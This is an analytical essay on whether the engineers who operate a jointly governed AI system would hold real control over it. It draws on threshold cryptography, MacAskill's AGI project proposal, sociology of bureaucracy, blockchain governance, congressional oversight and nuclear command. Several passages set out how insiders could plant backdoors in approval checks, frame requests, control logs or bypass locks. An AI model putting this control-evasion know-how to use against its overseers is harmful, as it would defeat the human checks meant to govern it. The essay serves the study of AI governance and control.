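# De facto control by the engineers who build and operate a jointly governed AI system

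## How joint control of an AI system works and where its staff stand

Under joint control of an AI system, several governments or institutions must agree before the system acts. Its proponents mostly fear that a very capable AI would give too much power to whoever commanded it alone. They would enforce joint approval with cryptographic keys instead of promises, so that the system stays locked until enough of the parties have used their keys to approve.

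The governing parties, the states or institutions whose joint approval the system requires, will act through ministers and officials. The operating staff, who write, deploy, maintain and monitor the system and its locks, will be engineers, possibly not very many of them. The parties have formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide. Whether they also have real authority, which is effective control over what happens, depends partly on what the engineers can do without the parties' involvement or against their wishes.

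No jointly governed AI system of this kind exists. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed "shareable execution control" as a research direction, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed shared governance of a model as an unsolved problem. Evidence about the staff therefore has to come from analogous settings, such as company boards, software firms, armies and international organisations, where a few people with special skills or access worked for others who could not do the work themselves.

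### Threshold approval

Most designs centre on threshold approval, which requires at least k of n key-holders to approve an action. The textbook *Cryptography* introduces it with the example of a bank that trusts none of its three senior tellers with the vault combination alone, but wants any two of them to be able to open the vault. The textbook also cites a 1992 Time magazine report that control of nuclear weapons in Russia followed a similar two-of-three rule.

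*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gave the standard method for splitting a secret among key-holders. In a small example, the secret is 6 and all sums are done modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 9, and uses the line q(x) = 6 + 9x. The three key-holders receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 4, 2 and 0. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out its value at x = 0 and recover the 6. A single holder has only one point, and exactly one line passes through it for each of the 11 possible secrets, so that holder learns nothing about the secret. To require k holders instead of two, the scheme replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which any k points determine but k − 1 points do not.

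If an action needs k of n approvals, any n − k + 1 holders can block it by refusing. In the bank example, any two tellers can do this. Shamir recognised that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group, so he recommended choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block the action.

In Shamir's own example, a company gives each executive a card with one share of its signing key, and a device takes any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs a cheque and destroys the copy. The difficulty is that the whole key briefly exists inside a machine that somebody else built. Shamir points out that nobody needs to protect the device against inspection, since it stores no secret. It does still need protection against alteration. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019), a bulletin of the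 US standards institute NIST, describes newer schemes in which the holders compute a signature together and never rebuild the key. It adds that a threshold alone does not make a system safer than a conventional one, because safety depends so much on how people build, connect and maintain the system.

### A concrete proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill applied the idea to AI in unusual detail in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note published by the research organisation Forethought and dated 26 January 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the note work in progress, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". In a footnote to the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has since become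 more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

His project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and so decide most questions by itself. A few decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the aims its developers train it towards. The design is modelled on Intelsat, the body behind the first global communications satellites. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), its point is to give other countries real influence over those few decisions while making the proposal easier for Washington to accept.

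Two technical safeguards back up the votes. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, and distribute parts to the founders. Unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders, six of the nine. A footnote suggests Shamir's scheme or something like it. The project would also spread its data centres across the founding countries, half of them in the United States, and fit them with kill switches that all founding members' leaders can access. MacAskill does not specify whether each leader could use a switch alone. If so, one founder could shut down a system that took six to start. *ARCHES* had already warned that if parties shut down a shared system too often, it stops being worth sharing.

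MacAskill proposes both devices to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. He does not intend them as a guard against the engineers, who would not be the project's own employees. The project would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the operating staff would work for a firm that nine governments had hired.

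### From vote to execution

The authorization machinery is the code, keys, hardware, interfaces, logs and procedures that turn the parties' approval into action. If the founders vote to deploy a new model, for example, they rely on this machinery to get it running.

Programmers must first write the voting rule as code, and MacAskill's note doesn't settle what that rule is. His main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, which the United States could reach without any other founder if countries that bought shares later voted with it. The code can implement only one of these rules. Six founders could also unlock the weights without the United States, even though everyone else together holds at most 48% of the votes and could never win a vote. An engineer could fix this by giving the United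 States four key shares and each other founder one, and setting the threshold at nine, so that unlocking the weights would require the United States and any five others. A programmer could easily treat this choice as a technical detail, although it determines how much power each founder has.

Few ministers will ever read any of the code. Other engineers compile it into a program and install the program on machines in several countries, which use chips and firmware from outside suppliers.

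Next the staff present the request to the key-holders. One working example is Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which operates the root key of the internet's domain name system. The key lets computers check that the answer to an address lookup is genuine. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers from outside the organisation to take part before anyone can activate the key. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) leaves much of the work to the staff. They write the script for each key ceremony, hold the combinations of the safes, repair the equipment and escort the officers at all times. Even an officer's own deposit box opens only with a second key that a staff member keeps. Before the ceremony, the staff check the signing request by comparing its fingerprint, a short string computed from the file, with the one the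 sender gives over a separate channel. PTI deliberately divides these duties so that nobody may hold the combinations of both safes or enter the ceremony room alone.

PTI schedules a signing ceremony once a quarter, whereas an AI model would work all day. The threshold protects the model least while it is running, because once six founders have unlocked the weights, ordinary access controls, which the staff administer, determine who can give it instructions. In principle the parties could keep the model encrypted while it runs, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* estimates that such methods would slow it about a hundredfold. It describes the main alternative, chips with a sealed area that can prove which program they are running, as still hypothetical for this purpose. An insider could also copy the unlocked weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*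 (2025) includes verifiable protection against insiders among the things an agreement would need, and warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years.

While the model runs, the staff keep the logs, which may be the parties' only record of what it did and on whose instruction. They also write the updates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a related design in which AI chips obey rules approved by several states. All of these states must sign each new set of rules, which lapses after a period such as three months, but a majority can extend the old set so that no single state gains leverage by refusing to sign. This protects against an obstructive state better than against obstructive engineers, because a majority of ministers can extend old code but cannot write the patch for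 a fault in it. Secret updates would also be hard to rule out. A signature proves that a key-holder approved an update, but according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proving that a key-holder did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key.

### Three powers of the staff

A staff veto is the power to stop an approved action by refusing, delaying or withholding what only the staff can supply. For example, six founders might approve a deployment, but the only team that can load the model reports every week that it is not ready. The founders may be unable to tell whether the team is being cautious or obstructive. Some designers want staff to have a version of this power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for an AI project under the US government, would let technical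 staff trigger an emergency pause and give a board binding authority over major steps. MacAskill seems to expect staff to have the informal version too. One reason he gives for the United States to accept partners is that it would help recruit the best American researchers, who might be reluctant to work for a government project or to put up with its security rules.

A backdoor is a hidden way to make the system act without the required approval. The engineer who writes the approval check might leave in an exception that treats a message only he can produce as the consent of six governments. Aarne and Petrie warn that reviewers may not find a subtle weakness in a finished design, and they mention the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted such weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They propose that partners who distrust one another design the system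 together and justify every choice. This would make it much harder for one country's engineers to hide a backdoor, but it would do little if engineers from different countries trust each other more than they trust their governments.

Framing power is the power to shape what the parties see and believe they are approving. A request headed "performance fixes" might also widen the set of systems the model can reach, and every signature on it would still be genuine. Framing can happen without a lie, or even intent, because somebody has to choose the few pages a minister will read. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that dangerous capabilities "will first be known to technical teams working directly with models", and so wants fixed triggers for reporting and a protected channel for dissent.

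Shamir's proof still holds in all these cases. A backdoor bypasses the count of keys, a veto takes effect after the count, and framing can get the required number of keys for the wrong request.

### A lone insider and a faction

A lone insider acts against the parties without help from colleagues. Brandão and colleagues give the example of a rogue bank employee who signs off high-value transactions. The usual safeguard is to require more people to sign off, which works very well against lone insiders. If three engineers must each sign off a release, and each independently has a one in a hundred chance of being willing to abuse it, the chance that all three are willing is one in a million.

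A faction is a group of staff who coordinate for a shared end that the governing parties have not approved. The risk from a faction can't be calculated by multiplying together the separate risks from each signer. If, for illustration, there is one chance in two hundred that the whole team comes to share a cause, such as a political programme or a conviction that the ministers are about to do something terrible, then the risk is at least one in two hundred whether three people must sign or thirty. Extra signatures add safety to the extent that the signers' loyalties are independent, and people who train together, work together and read the same things may not be very independent.

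Even a short-lived faction could do a great deal of harm with one well-timed act. To last, a faction needs members who are hard to replace, or the parties will dismiss them at the first sign of trouble. In MacAskill's draft treaty the choice of company is a major decision, so the parties could switch contractors only with two-thirds of the votes, and the United States could block the change. The members must also be hard to observe, which is easier for people who keep the logs. Finally, they must be able to coordinate, which means agreeing on an aim and trusting one another with it. In a small team this may happen without a plot, through years of shared work. If the parties watch the engineers closely and could replace them within a month, the ability to coordinate gives the engineers roughly the power of a trade union.

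### Four views

People disagree about how much any of this matters. On the most pessimistic view, the staff who run the system control it, and the parties' votes become a formality once only the staff understand what is being voted on. Others reply that institutions have long controlled experts with superior knowledge through law, budgets, rival advice and the threat of dismissal. Those who favor a more technical approach hope to make the staff's loyalty irrelevant, since outsiders who can check the code, hardware and logs themselves need not trust the people who made them. Some argue instead that the leaders above the staff are more likely to abuse the system, and that engineers who can refuse an order are a protection worth keeping.

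## The view that those who run the machinery rule it

Two German sociologists developed the pessimistic view around 1910, when ministries and mass parties were becoming too complicated for the people nominally in charge of them.

### Weber on officials and their masters

Max Weber (1864–1920) thought that a trained official normally has the upper hand over the politician he serves. Weber (1946), in *From Max Weber*, a posthumous English selection, compared the political master to a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this was true whether the master was a parliament, an elected president, a hereditary king or a whole people that can hold referendums, because the official has the training and does the work every day. The official also has the files. Weber listed knowledge of them among the advantages of trained officials over amateurs, in a passage that the anthology *Theoretical Genealogies*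 reprints in another translation.

Officials extend this lead through secrecy. Weber granted that diplomats and soldiers have real reasons to keep secrets, but he thought officials keep them far beyond the areas where those reasons apply. By his account, Prussia published only statistics that could not harm the bureaucracy's plans, and the Persian shah's treasury officials used a secret script. Officials also resist a parliament's attempts to gather information through its own experts, because a badly informed parliament is weak.

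Even an absolute ruler depends on his officials. Frederick the Great issued decrees abolishing serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought a constitutional king was stronger in one respect, because he hears public criticism of his officials and so doesn't depend on them for everything he knows. A joint AI project would probably keep much of its work secret for security reasons, which would put its governments closer to the absolute monarch's position. They might hold every formal power over the engineers and still hear about the system only from them. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole later built a formal model of authority around the same gap in information.

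Weber did not conclude that officials rule. He left open whether their power was growing, and he rejected the most obvious reason for thinking so, that they are indispensable. He pointed out that if this were enough, slaves would have held power wherever they did the work. A single official can't start or stop the bureaucracy, and a monarch can usually replace an awkward one with an ambitious junior. Only officials with money of their own can afford to risk their posts. AI engineers seem harder to replace than Prussian clerks, since few people can do their work, and better able to risk their posts, since other firms would gladly hire them.

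Weber also observed that a bureaucracy will work for anybody who gains control of it. An occupying army needs to replace only the top officials, because everyone, including the enemy, wants the administration to keep running. A disciplined staff with no wish to rule could therefore still give control of an AI system to whoever took over the system's management. In MacAskill's project, that might be the head of the contracting company as easily as a government.

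### Michels and the German Social Democrats

In 1911, Robert Michels made the stronger claim that organisations produce oligarchy, or rule by a few, whatever their members want. His main evidence came from the German Social Democrats, a party committed to democracy in which he had been active from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

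*Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970), a reprinted selection from Michels's book, argues that workers are weak unless they organise, but ten thousand of them can't keep meeting to run a union, so they appoint delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. Early leagues of Italian farm workers wouldn't let a representative open wage talks without a written authority signed by every member, and many early English unions appointed their delegates by rotation or by lot. As the work gets harder, a delegate needs to know some law, read accounts and speak well, and somebody picked by lot may be able to do none of this. The organisation starts to train specialists and pay them salaries. The members have their own jobs, so they make do with summary reports. By then they control the specialists in name only and can't replace them at short notice.

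Michels, who summed up his law as "Who says organization, says oligarchy," could point to much of this in the German party. The party had run a school for its officials in Berlin since 1906. Of 141 students he counted for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 went back to manual work. In some places the local leaders nominated one another in turn as delegates to the party's congresses, and the members rarely objected or even noticed.

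This is weak evidence for a law. The party's ideals should have made oligarchy less likely, but Michels thought Germans unusually deferential and this party more solidly organised than any other socialist party, and both traits would have made oligarchy more likely. Some broader evidence comes from *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014), which tested the idea on the internal records of 683 wikis that had grown large and complex, and reported that the data supported Michels. For open-source software, *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) still treated the question as open.

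Only part of the argument applies to a jointly governed AI system. Nine governments are few enough to meet around a table, so they don't need delegates for the same reason ten thousand workers do. But they do need specialists, and Michels thought this need was the main cause of oligarchy.

Michels and Weber seem to disagree about indispensability. Michels called it the leader's principal source of power, and described how Bismarck repeatedly got his way with the old emperor, William I, by offering to resign. Weber noted that when Bismarck eventually left office, his ministers carried on almost as before. Both observations can be true, because the threat worked for as long as the emperor believed it, and he never tested it. Slaves couldn't make this threat because they couldn't resign. A staff veto would also depend partly on what the governing parties believe. If they had once run the AI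 system for a month without its usual engineers, they would have a much better idea of how seriously to take a threat to resign.

### The printers' union

Michels accepted that members who can't govern can still replace their leaders, but he thought they needed a rival group of leaders to do it, and that the old leaders usually absorbed their rivals. When a youth movement grew up in the German party, for example, the leaders gave it a central committee on which party and union officials outnumbered the young socialists eight to four.

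The best-known reply is *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman. It describes the International Typographical Union, a union of North American printers in which the officers' rivals stayed independent. Two lasting parties competed for its offices, and sitting officers did lose elections. An opposition that expects to win next time has a reason to find out what the incumbents are hiding, and it has people ready to replace them. Printers also had clubs and friendships that the officers didn't control, where an opposition could form. An officer who lost could return to the print shop without losing much pay or standing, so he had less reason to hold on to office. The three sociologists treated the union as an exception and were not optimistic that many other organisations could copy it.

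For an AI system, the nearest equivalent would be two engineering teams, each able to run it and each with something to gain by reporting the other's failures. This would be expensive, and it would give more people access to the system. Ministers would also often be unable to tell which team was right when the two disagreed, whereas the voters in the printers' union were printers themselves and could judge whether an officer was talking nonsense.

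### Developers of leaderless blockchains

A blockchain is a ledger, such as a record of who owns which coins, stored as matching copies on many computers. Operators called miners add new entries, and whoever changes the software they all run can change the rules. Enthusiasts call such systems decentralised, or even "trustless", because no company or official is in charge.

*In Code(rs) We Trust* (Walch, 2019) argues that people still have to trust someone, but now it is a few software developers instead of company directors. Anyone may propose a change to Bitcoin's code, for instance, but only a small group of core developers can put it into a release. In March 2013, two versions of Bitcoin's software began producing different ledgers. The developers chose which ledger should count, then persuaded some miners to go back to the older software, although this cost those miners a lot of money.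 Walch compares such developers to fiduciaries, such as doctors and trustees, who owe a legal duty of loyalty because their clients can't check their work.

Walch's examples also include a staff veto. The only maintainer of a wallet program for the currency Zcash threatened to quit and start a competing blockchain because nobody was paying him, and he was quickly funded. But Walch counts anyone who settles the policy behind the code as a "developer", even if they write none of it, so it is partly true by definition that developers govern.

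### The Ethereum fork of 2016

Ethereum is a blockchain that also runs programs. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in one of them, an investment fund called the DAO, and took more than $50 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. On the day of the theft, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin told users that a delay built into the fund's code would keep the attacker from withdrawing the money for about 27 days (*CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, 2016). He asked miners to run a proposed fix if they agreed with it.

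The developers first offered a freeze on the fund's money. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) explained that miners could vote for it by switching on an option in the new release of Geth, a program many of them ran. Miners who left the option off, or never installed the release, counted as voting against it.

The plan that went ahead was a hard fork, a rule change that splits the ledger in two unless everybody adopts it. It would move the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. In *To fork or not to fork*, posted on 15 July, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no single body could make this decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, which supported much of the development. The same post gave the specification that the developers were already building into Geth, and said that an online poll would decide whether Geth followed the fork by default. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is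 Done* reported that 87% of the vote was in favour, but according to Walch, very few holders took part.

The fork happened on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners followed it. Anyone who installed the update but wanted to stay on the old chain had to switch on an option to oppose the fork. Leaving the settings alone now meant choosing intervention, though less than a month earlier it had counted as a vote against it.

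The developers chose the remedy, the timetable, the form of the question and the default, which gave them a great deal of power to frame the decision. Fortune (2016) reported that they also lobbied for the fork. However, they could not make miners run the software, and the fork would have failed if most miners had refused. It is also hard to tell the developers' power from persuasion here, because many people may simply have wanted the money returned. A change that most users opposed would have been a much better test of the developers' power.

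Later evidence suggests that influence remained concentrated. Fracassi, Khoja and Schär found in *Decentralized Crypto Governance* that thousands of people join Ethereum's public discussions but a core group does most to shape its proposals. According to Crypto Valley Journal's account of the study, ten people were responsible for 68% of the proposals Ethereum adopted. Péter Szilágyi, who had announced the 2016 freeze and went on to lead Geth's development, complained in a letter he made public in October 2025 that a small inner circle shapes Ethereum, as reported in The Block's *Former Ethereum Foundation developer questions Buterin's influence, sparking debate* (2025).

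### Freedom to leave

Some miners and developers rejected the fork and kept the old chain going under the name Ethereum Classic. They needed nobody's permission, since the code was public and their computers already held the ledger. They also kept their stake, since everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both chains, as Buterin (2016) confirmed in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. The possibility of such a split restrains developers. They have no power if nobody runs their software, so they have to consider how many people a change will drive away.

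Walch thinks people make too much of this freedom. A holding may become worthless before its owner can sell it. Company directors also owe duties to shareholders, even though shareholders can sell. Users can leave developers they dislike only by giving up most of what those developers provide. The dissenters, for example, had to manage without the Ethereum name, the main developers and the foundation's support.

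A government in a joint AI project might not have even this much freedom. Under MacAskill's design, a founder that left would keep one share of a key that needs six, and perhaps the data centres on its soil. It could not keep using the old version because it would not have a working copy. Giving every founder a copy would restore the freedom to leave, but it would also let any founder run the model alone, which joint control is meant to prevent. A founder could still threaten to stop paying or to use a kill switch, but carrying out either threat would hurt the other governments as well as the engineers.

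The governments could, however, jointly replace the engineers with a different team. How much this possibility restrains the engineers depends on how long a new team would need to take over. If it needed only a few weeks, the engineers would be in roughly the position of Ethereum's developers, but if it needed two years, they would be closer to Michels's party leaders.

### What the view predicts

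If the view is right, a joint AI project should change recognisably as it ages. Ministers would at first send requests back and sometimes refuse them, but later they would approve them more quickly and ask fewer questions. The senior engineers would start choosing their own successors and finding security reasons to keep outside experts away, and arguments about deadlines would tend to end once somebody mentioned resigning.

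Conflicts between governments and engineers would be better evidence than a high approval rate for the engineers' proposals, because the rate would also be high if engineers proposed only what ministers wanted. It would count against the view if governments regularly got their way when the staff wanted something else, especially on technical questions, or if they dismissed a chief engineer and the system kept running. Such evidence would weaken the case of Michels, who claimed to have found a law, more than that of Weber, who claimed only that experts normally have the advantage.

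## The view that institutions can bind their experts

The main reply to Weber came from American political scientists who studied how Congress deals with federal agencies. They argued that a principal, meaning someone who delegates a task, can often control an agent without understanding the agent's work. They were responding to many critics who had concluded that Congress had given its power away, since its members know much less about drugs, aircraft or air pollution than the officials who regulate them and rarely seem to check on those officials.

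Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, answered Weber directly. They argued that when a legislature can still reward and punish officials, it abdicates by delegating only if it can't tell helpful actions from harmful ones. By this argument, the governments in a joint AI project need to know whether the engineers' latest update serves them and be able to act if it doesn't, but they don't need to read the code. Acting may be harder for them than for Congress, because punishing the engineers could mean losing the use of the system.

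### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways of finding out what an agency is doing. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect agencies routinely to look for trouble. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for the people an agency has affected to complain. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, later explained that legislators prefer alarms because alarms take less of their time, bring them only the trouble that voters care about, and let them claim credit for fixing it. A Congress that seems idle may therefore be in control, because officials know who will complain if they misbehave.

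Congress would also seem idle if it had abdicated, so better evidence comes from cases where its wishes changed. McCubbins cites a study in which the Federal Trade Commission changed its mix of cases after the 1978 election altered the membership of its Senate oversight committee. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight significantly affects agencies, although he thinks Congress is poorly designed for the job. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) reports that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

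Oversight that relies on complaints ("fire alarms") would probably work less well for an AI system than for a pollution agency. A factory owner notices when a new rule costs him money, but nobody outside may notice when engineers widen what a model is allowed to do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that models used only inside a company get little outside scrutiny. The people best placed to complain are often other engineers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving them a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, and a representative to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

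Her model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it to its final recipients. If an AI project copied this arrangement, whoever ran the channel could hold back complaints about themselves.

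Oversight that relies on complaints also requires someone to act on them. Hall and Miler (2008) note that procedures may reduce the need for legislators to intervene but do not remove it. When nine governments share control, each has some reason to leave a tedious technical complaint to the others.

### Deciding whom to believe

Lupia and McCubbins list three sources from which a legislator can learn about an agency. She can watch it herself, but this takes so much time that she loses much of the benefit of delegating. She can ask the officials, who may not want to tell her. Or she can ask an informed outsider, who may lie. In their model, an agency has proposed a new policy, and a legislature that doesn't know what the policy would do must choose between it and the existing one. How well it chooses depends on whether it can learn from the people who do know.

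*Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) summarises what makes an outsider more believable: he loses something by speaking up, he would be penalised for lying, for example through a damaged reputation, or he is known to want what the legislature wants. Suppose a founding government complains that an update weakens the approval check. If every complaint suspends the system for a week, and the complaining government loses as much from this as the others do, the others have some reason to take the complaint seriously. If a government loses nothing by complaining and wants to slow the project down, it might complain about every update.

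Bawn adds that affected groups usually hold more extreme views than either Congress or the agency, and that Congress usually knows what those views are. This can help in a jointly governed system, because if the founding government most suspicious of the engineers says an update is harmless, the others can probably worry less about it.

None of this helps if the governments reward the wrong things. *Over-Accountability* (Stephenson and Gersen, 2014) shows that a rational but poorly informed principal will sometimes reward bad actions over good ones, and that stronger accountability then makes the agent behave worse. For example, ministers can easily see when an AI system is offline but can't see a weakness in its security. If they punish engineers for every outage, the engineers will learn to put off security repairs that require taking the system offline.

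### Procedures fixed in advance

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control*, treat procedures as a second means of control alongside monitoring, rewards and punishments. Their 1989 article, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explains why politicians can't rely on correcting an agency after it acts, even if they see everything it does.

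The argument works with one dimension and three governments, each with a veto over any change. The governments disagree about how cautious an AI system should be. On a scale from 0 to 10, they want 2, 5 and 9, and they agree on 5. The engineers then set it to 7. The government that wanted 9 prefers 7 to 5, so it vetoes a return to the agreement. The engineers could choose anything from 2 to 9, and at least one government would veto any change. If the engineers chose 10, all three governments would want to lower it, but the one that wanted 9 would still veto anything below 8, including the original 5.

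McCubbins and his co-authors argue that something similar happened to American clean-air policy. Court decisions in the 1970s changed what the 1970 law required, and Congress could not restore its original bargain. The three political scientists acknowledge that their simple model has only one round. Governments that expect to work together for years might defend a bargain they no longer like so others will do the same for them.

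Under the double two-thirds rule in MacAskill's project, the United States alone could block a correction to the model's aims, and so could any four other founders together. Engineers who drifted from the agreed aims would be safe from correction as long as the United States or four other founders liked the change.

The remedy is to make officials act slowly and in public, before anybody knows who will gain from a change. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American agency must announce that it is considering a new policy, invite comments, address the evidence it receives and leave a record. This gives politicians time to object while the old policy is still in force. An equivalent rule for AI might require engineers to send every proposed update to all nine governments 30 days before installing it, and to keep the old version running unless the governments approve the new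 one.

Procedures can also assign the burden of proof. McCubbins contrasts two American laws. A company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and fewer new drugs reach the market each year than in other countries. For industrial chemicals, a 1976 law instead required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a chemical was hazardous. As of 1999, the agency had not managed to regulate any of the about 50,000 chemicals under its jurisdiction, except those that posed an imminent risk. It is often very hard to prove that an AI update is safe or that it is dangerous, so whoever has the burden of proof will probably lose most of the arguments.

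The evidence on procedures is mixed. The 1987 and 1989 articles also claimed that legislators use procedures to tilt an agency towards the groups they favour. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested this on a reform of how Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, pays doctors, and found the opposite of what the theory predicted. This is only one case, and it is weak evidence on whether advance notice prevents unpleasant surprises. A bigger problem for the analogy is that judges whom American agencies don't control enforce those agencies' procedures, while the engineers of an AI system might write the program that enforces the 30-day wait. Some people hope to solve this with cryptographic checks that outsiders can run themselves.

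### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person or team can complete it alone. One team might write an update to the AI system, another review it, a third install it and a fourth keep the logs. Congress has similarly divided tasks between agencies. McCubbins describes how a research institute originally had to identify a workplace hazard before the Occupational Safety and Health Administration could issue a rule about it. The two-person rule applies the idea to a single step by requiring two people to carry it out together while each watches the other.

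If 5% of the staff are disloyal, an engineer working alone has a one in 20 chance of being disloyal. If pairs are chosen at random and each person's disloyalty is independent of the other's, the chance that both members of a pair are disloyal is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400.

A one in 400 chance that both members of a pair are disloyal is less reassuring when there are many pairs. With 100 staff, five of them disloyal, and a new random pair every day, there is about an even chance that two disloyal people will work together within a year. But they would also have to recognise each other. A disloyal engineer who sounds out a random partner will be talking to a loyal one about 96% of the time, and the loyal one can report him. The rule therefore protects the system partly by giving everybody near it a chance to raise the alarm.

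If a faction controls who is paired, this protection disappears. Even with only five people in a hundred, it can put two of its members on the same shift, and the paperwork will still show two signatures. The governments could draw the pairs themselves, by lot and at short notice, but a random draw needs a large pool of people who can do the work. If only three engineers understand the approval check, and two of them are close friends, a lottery won't help much. Rotating people between posts might enlarge the pool, but they would be somewhat less skilled at each one.

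The second person must also understand what the first is doing. In American nuclear forces, the two-person rule requires each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. This requirement is easier to meet with a checklist than with a large code change, which can take as much skill to review properly as to write. A tired reviewer can formally satisfy the rule by approving whatever a colleague sends.

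AI companies publish little about how they handle these risks. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators how many people have each level of access to their most capable internal models, how they vet those people, and how they log and monitor those people's activity. Companies would submit this information confidentially, since it could help a malicious insider. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations on insider threats go beyond current industry practice.

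### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear command is probably the best test of the view. Presidents and ministers can't guard, maintain or fire the weapons themselves, so they depend on soldiers who could do enormous harm by disobeying. No American crew has ever fired a nuclear weapon without authority. This is encouraging, although nobody knows how many crews would have tried if the safeguards had been weaker.

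Pairing doesn't help if a whole unit turns disloyal, or if an ally's army seizes the weapons it is hosting. A coded lock requires approval from someone elsewhere, because the weapon won't detonate without a code that the unit doesn't hold. President Kennedy ordered such locks on 6 June 1962, in a memorandum titled *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*. The memorandum covered the weapons sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, though people often describe it as a decision to lock the American arsenal. It did not cover the Minuteman missiles, which the United States kept at home in underground silos. In August 1963 a US Department of Defense memorandum, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, was still putting off a decision about them until a feasibility report was ready.

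War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that a president who orders a strike must answer a duty officer's challenge with a code from a laminated card. If the answer is right, the officer takes the order as genuine and passes it on. This check protects against impostors, but it relies on the people further down the chain to wait for a genuine order. A lock on the weapon removes that reliance, unless they already know the code.

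The political scientist Peter Feaver described the trade-off as between "always" and "never". Governments want weapons that always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never work otherwise. Most safeguards improve one and weaken the other. In the earlier example, requiring a second person cut the chance of a disloyal launch from one in 20 to one in 400. But if each person is available 98% of the time, it also raised the chance that a proper order fails from 2% to about 4%.

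Governments that fear a surprise attack care a lot about those extra two points. Blair (2014), reviewing the journalist Eric Schlosser's investigation, wrote that the perceived need for readily usable weapons had overridden concern for their safety, and that presidents and defense secretaries often didn't know how large the dangers were. Some politicians later shared the concern. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch, according to the National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019).

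### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

Bruce Blair, who wrote that review, was a Minuteman launch officer while serving in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he described asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on these missiles. McNamara believed they had protected the force. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, had set the unlock codes to all zeros because it worried that the locks would interfere with a launch order. By Blair's account, the checklist required crews to confirm that the panel still showed zeros, and this practice continued until 1977.

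In 2014 the Air Force denied Blair's account, telling the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair knew the procedure first-hand, at least for the years he served, and gave details that a colleague could have contradicted. The denial came about 40 years later from the service whose conduct was in question, but it was official and specific. The public evidence doesn't seem to settle the matter, although Blair's account is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding.

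If Blair was right, the operators resolved Feaver's trade-off in favour of "always" without telling the man who thought he had chosen otherwise. They sincerely thought that a missile that failed to launch was the greater danger, so it took no conspiracy or disloyalty to the country. Engineers could bypass an approval check for similar reasons if it kept delaying urgent repairs. But the case doesn't entirely count against the view that institutions can bind their experts, because inspection failed more than expertise did, and an inspector who read the checklist would have found the problem in minutes.

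### Emergency access

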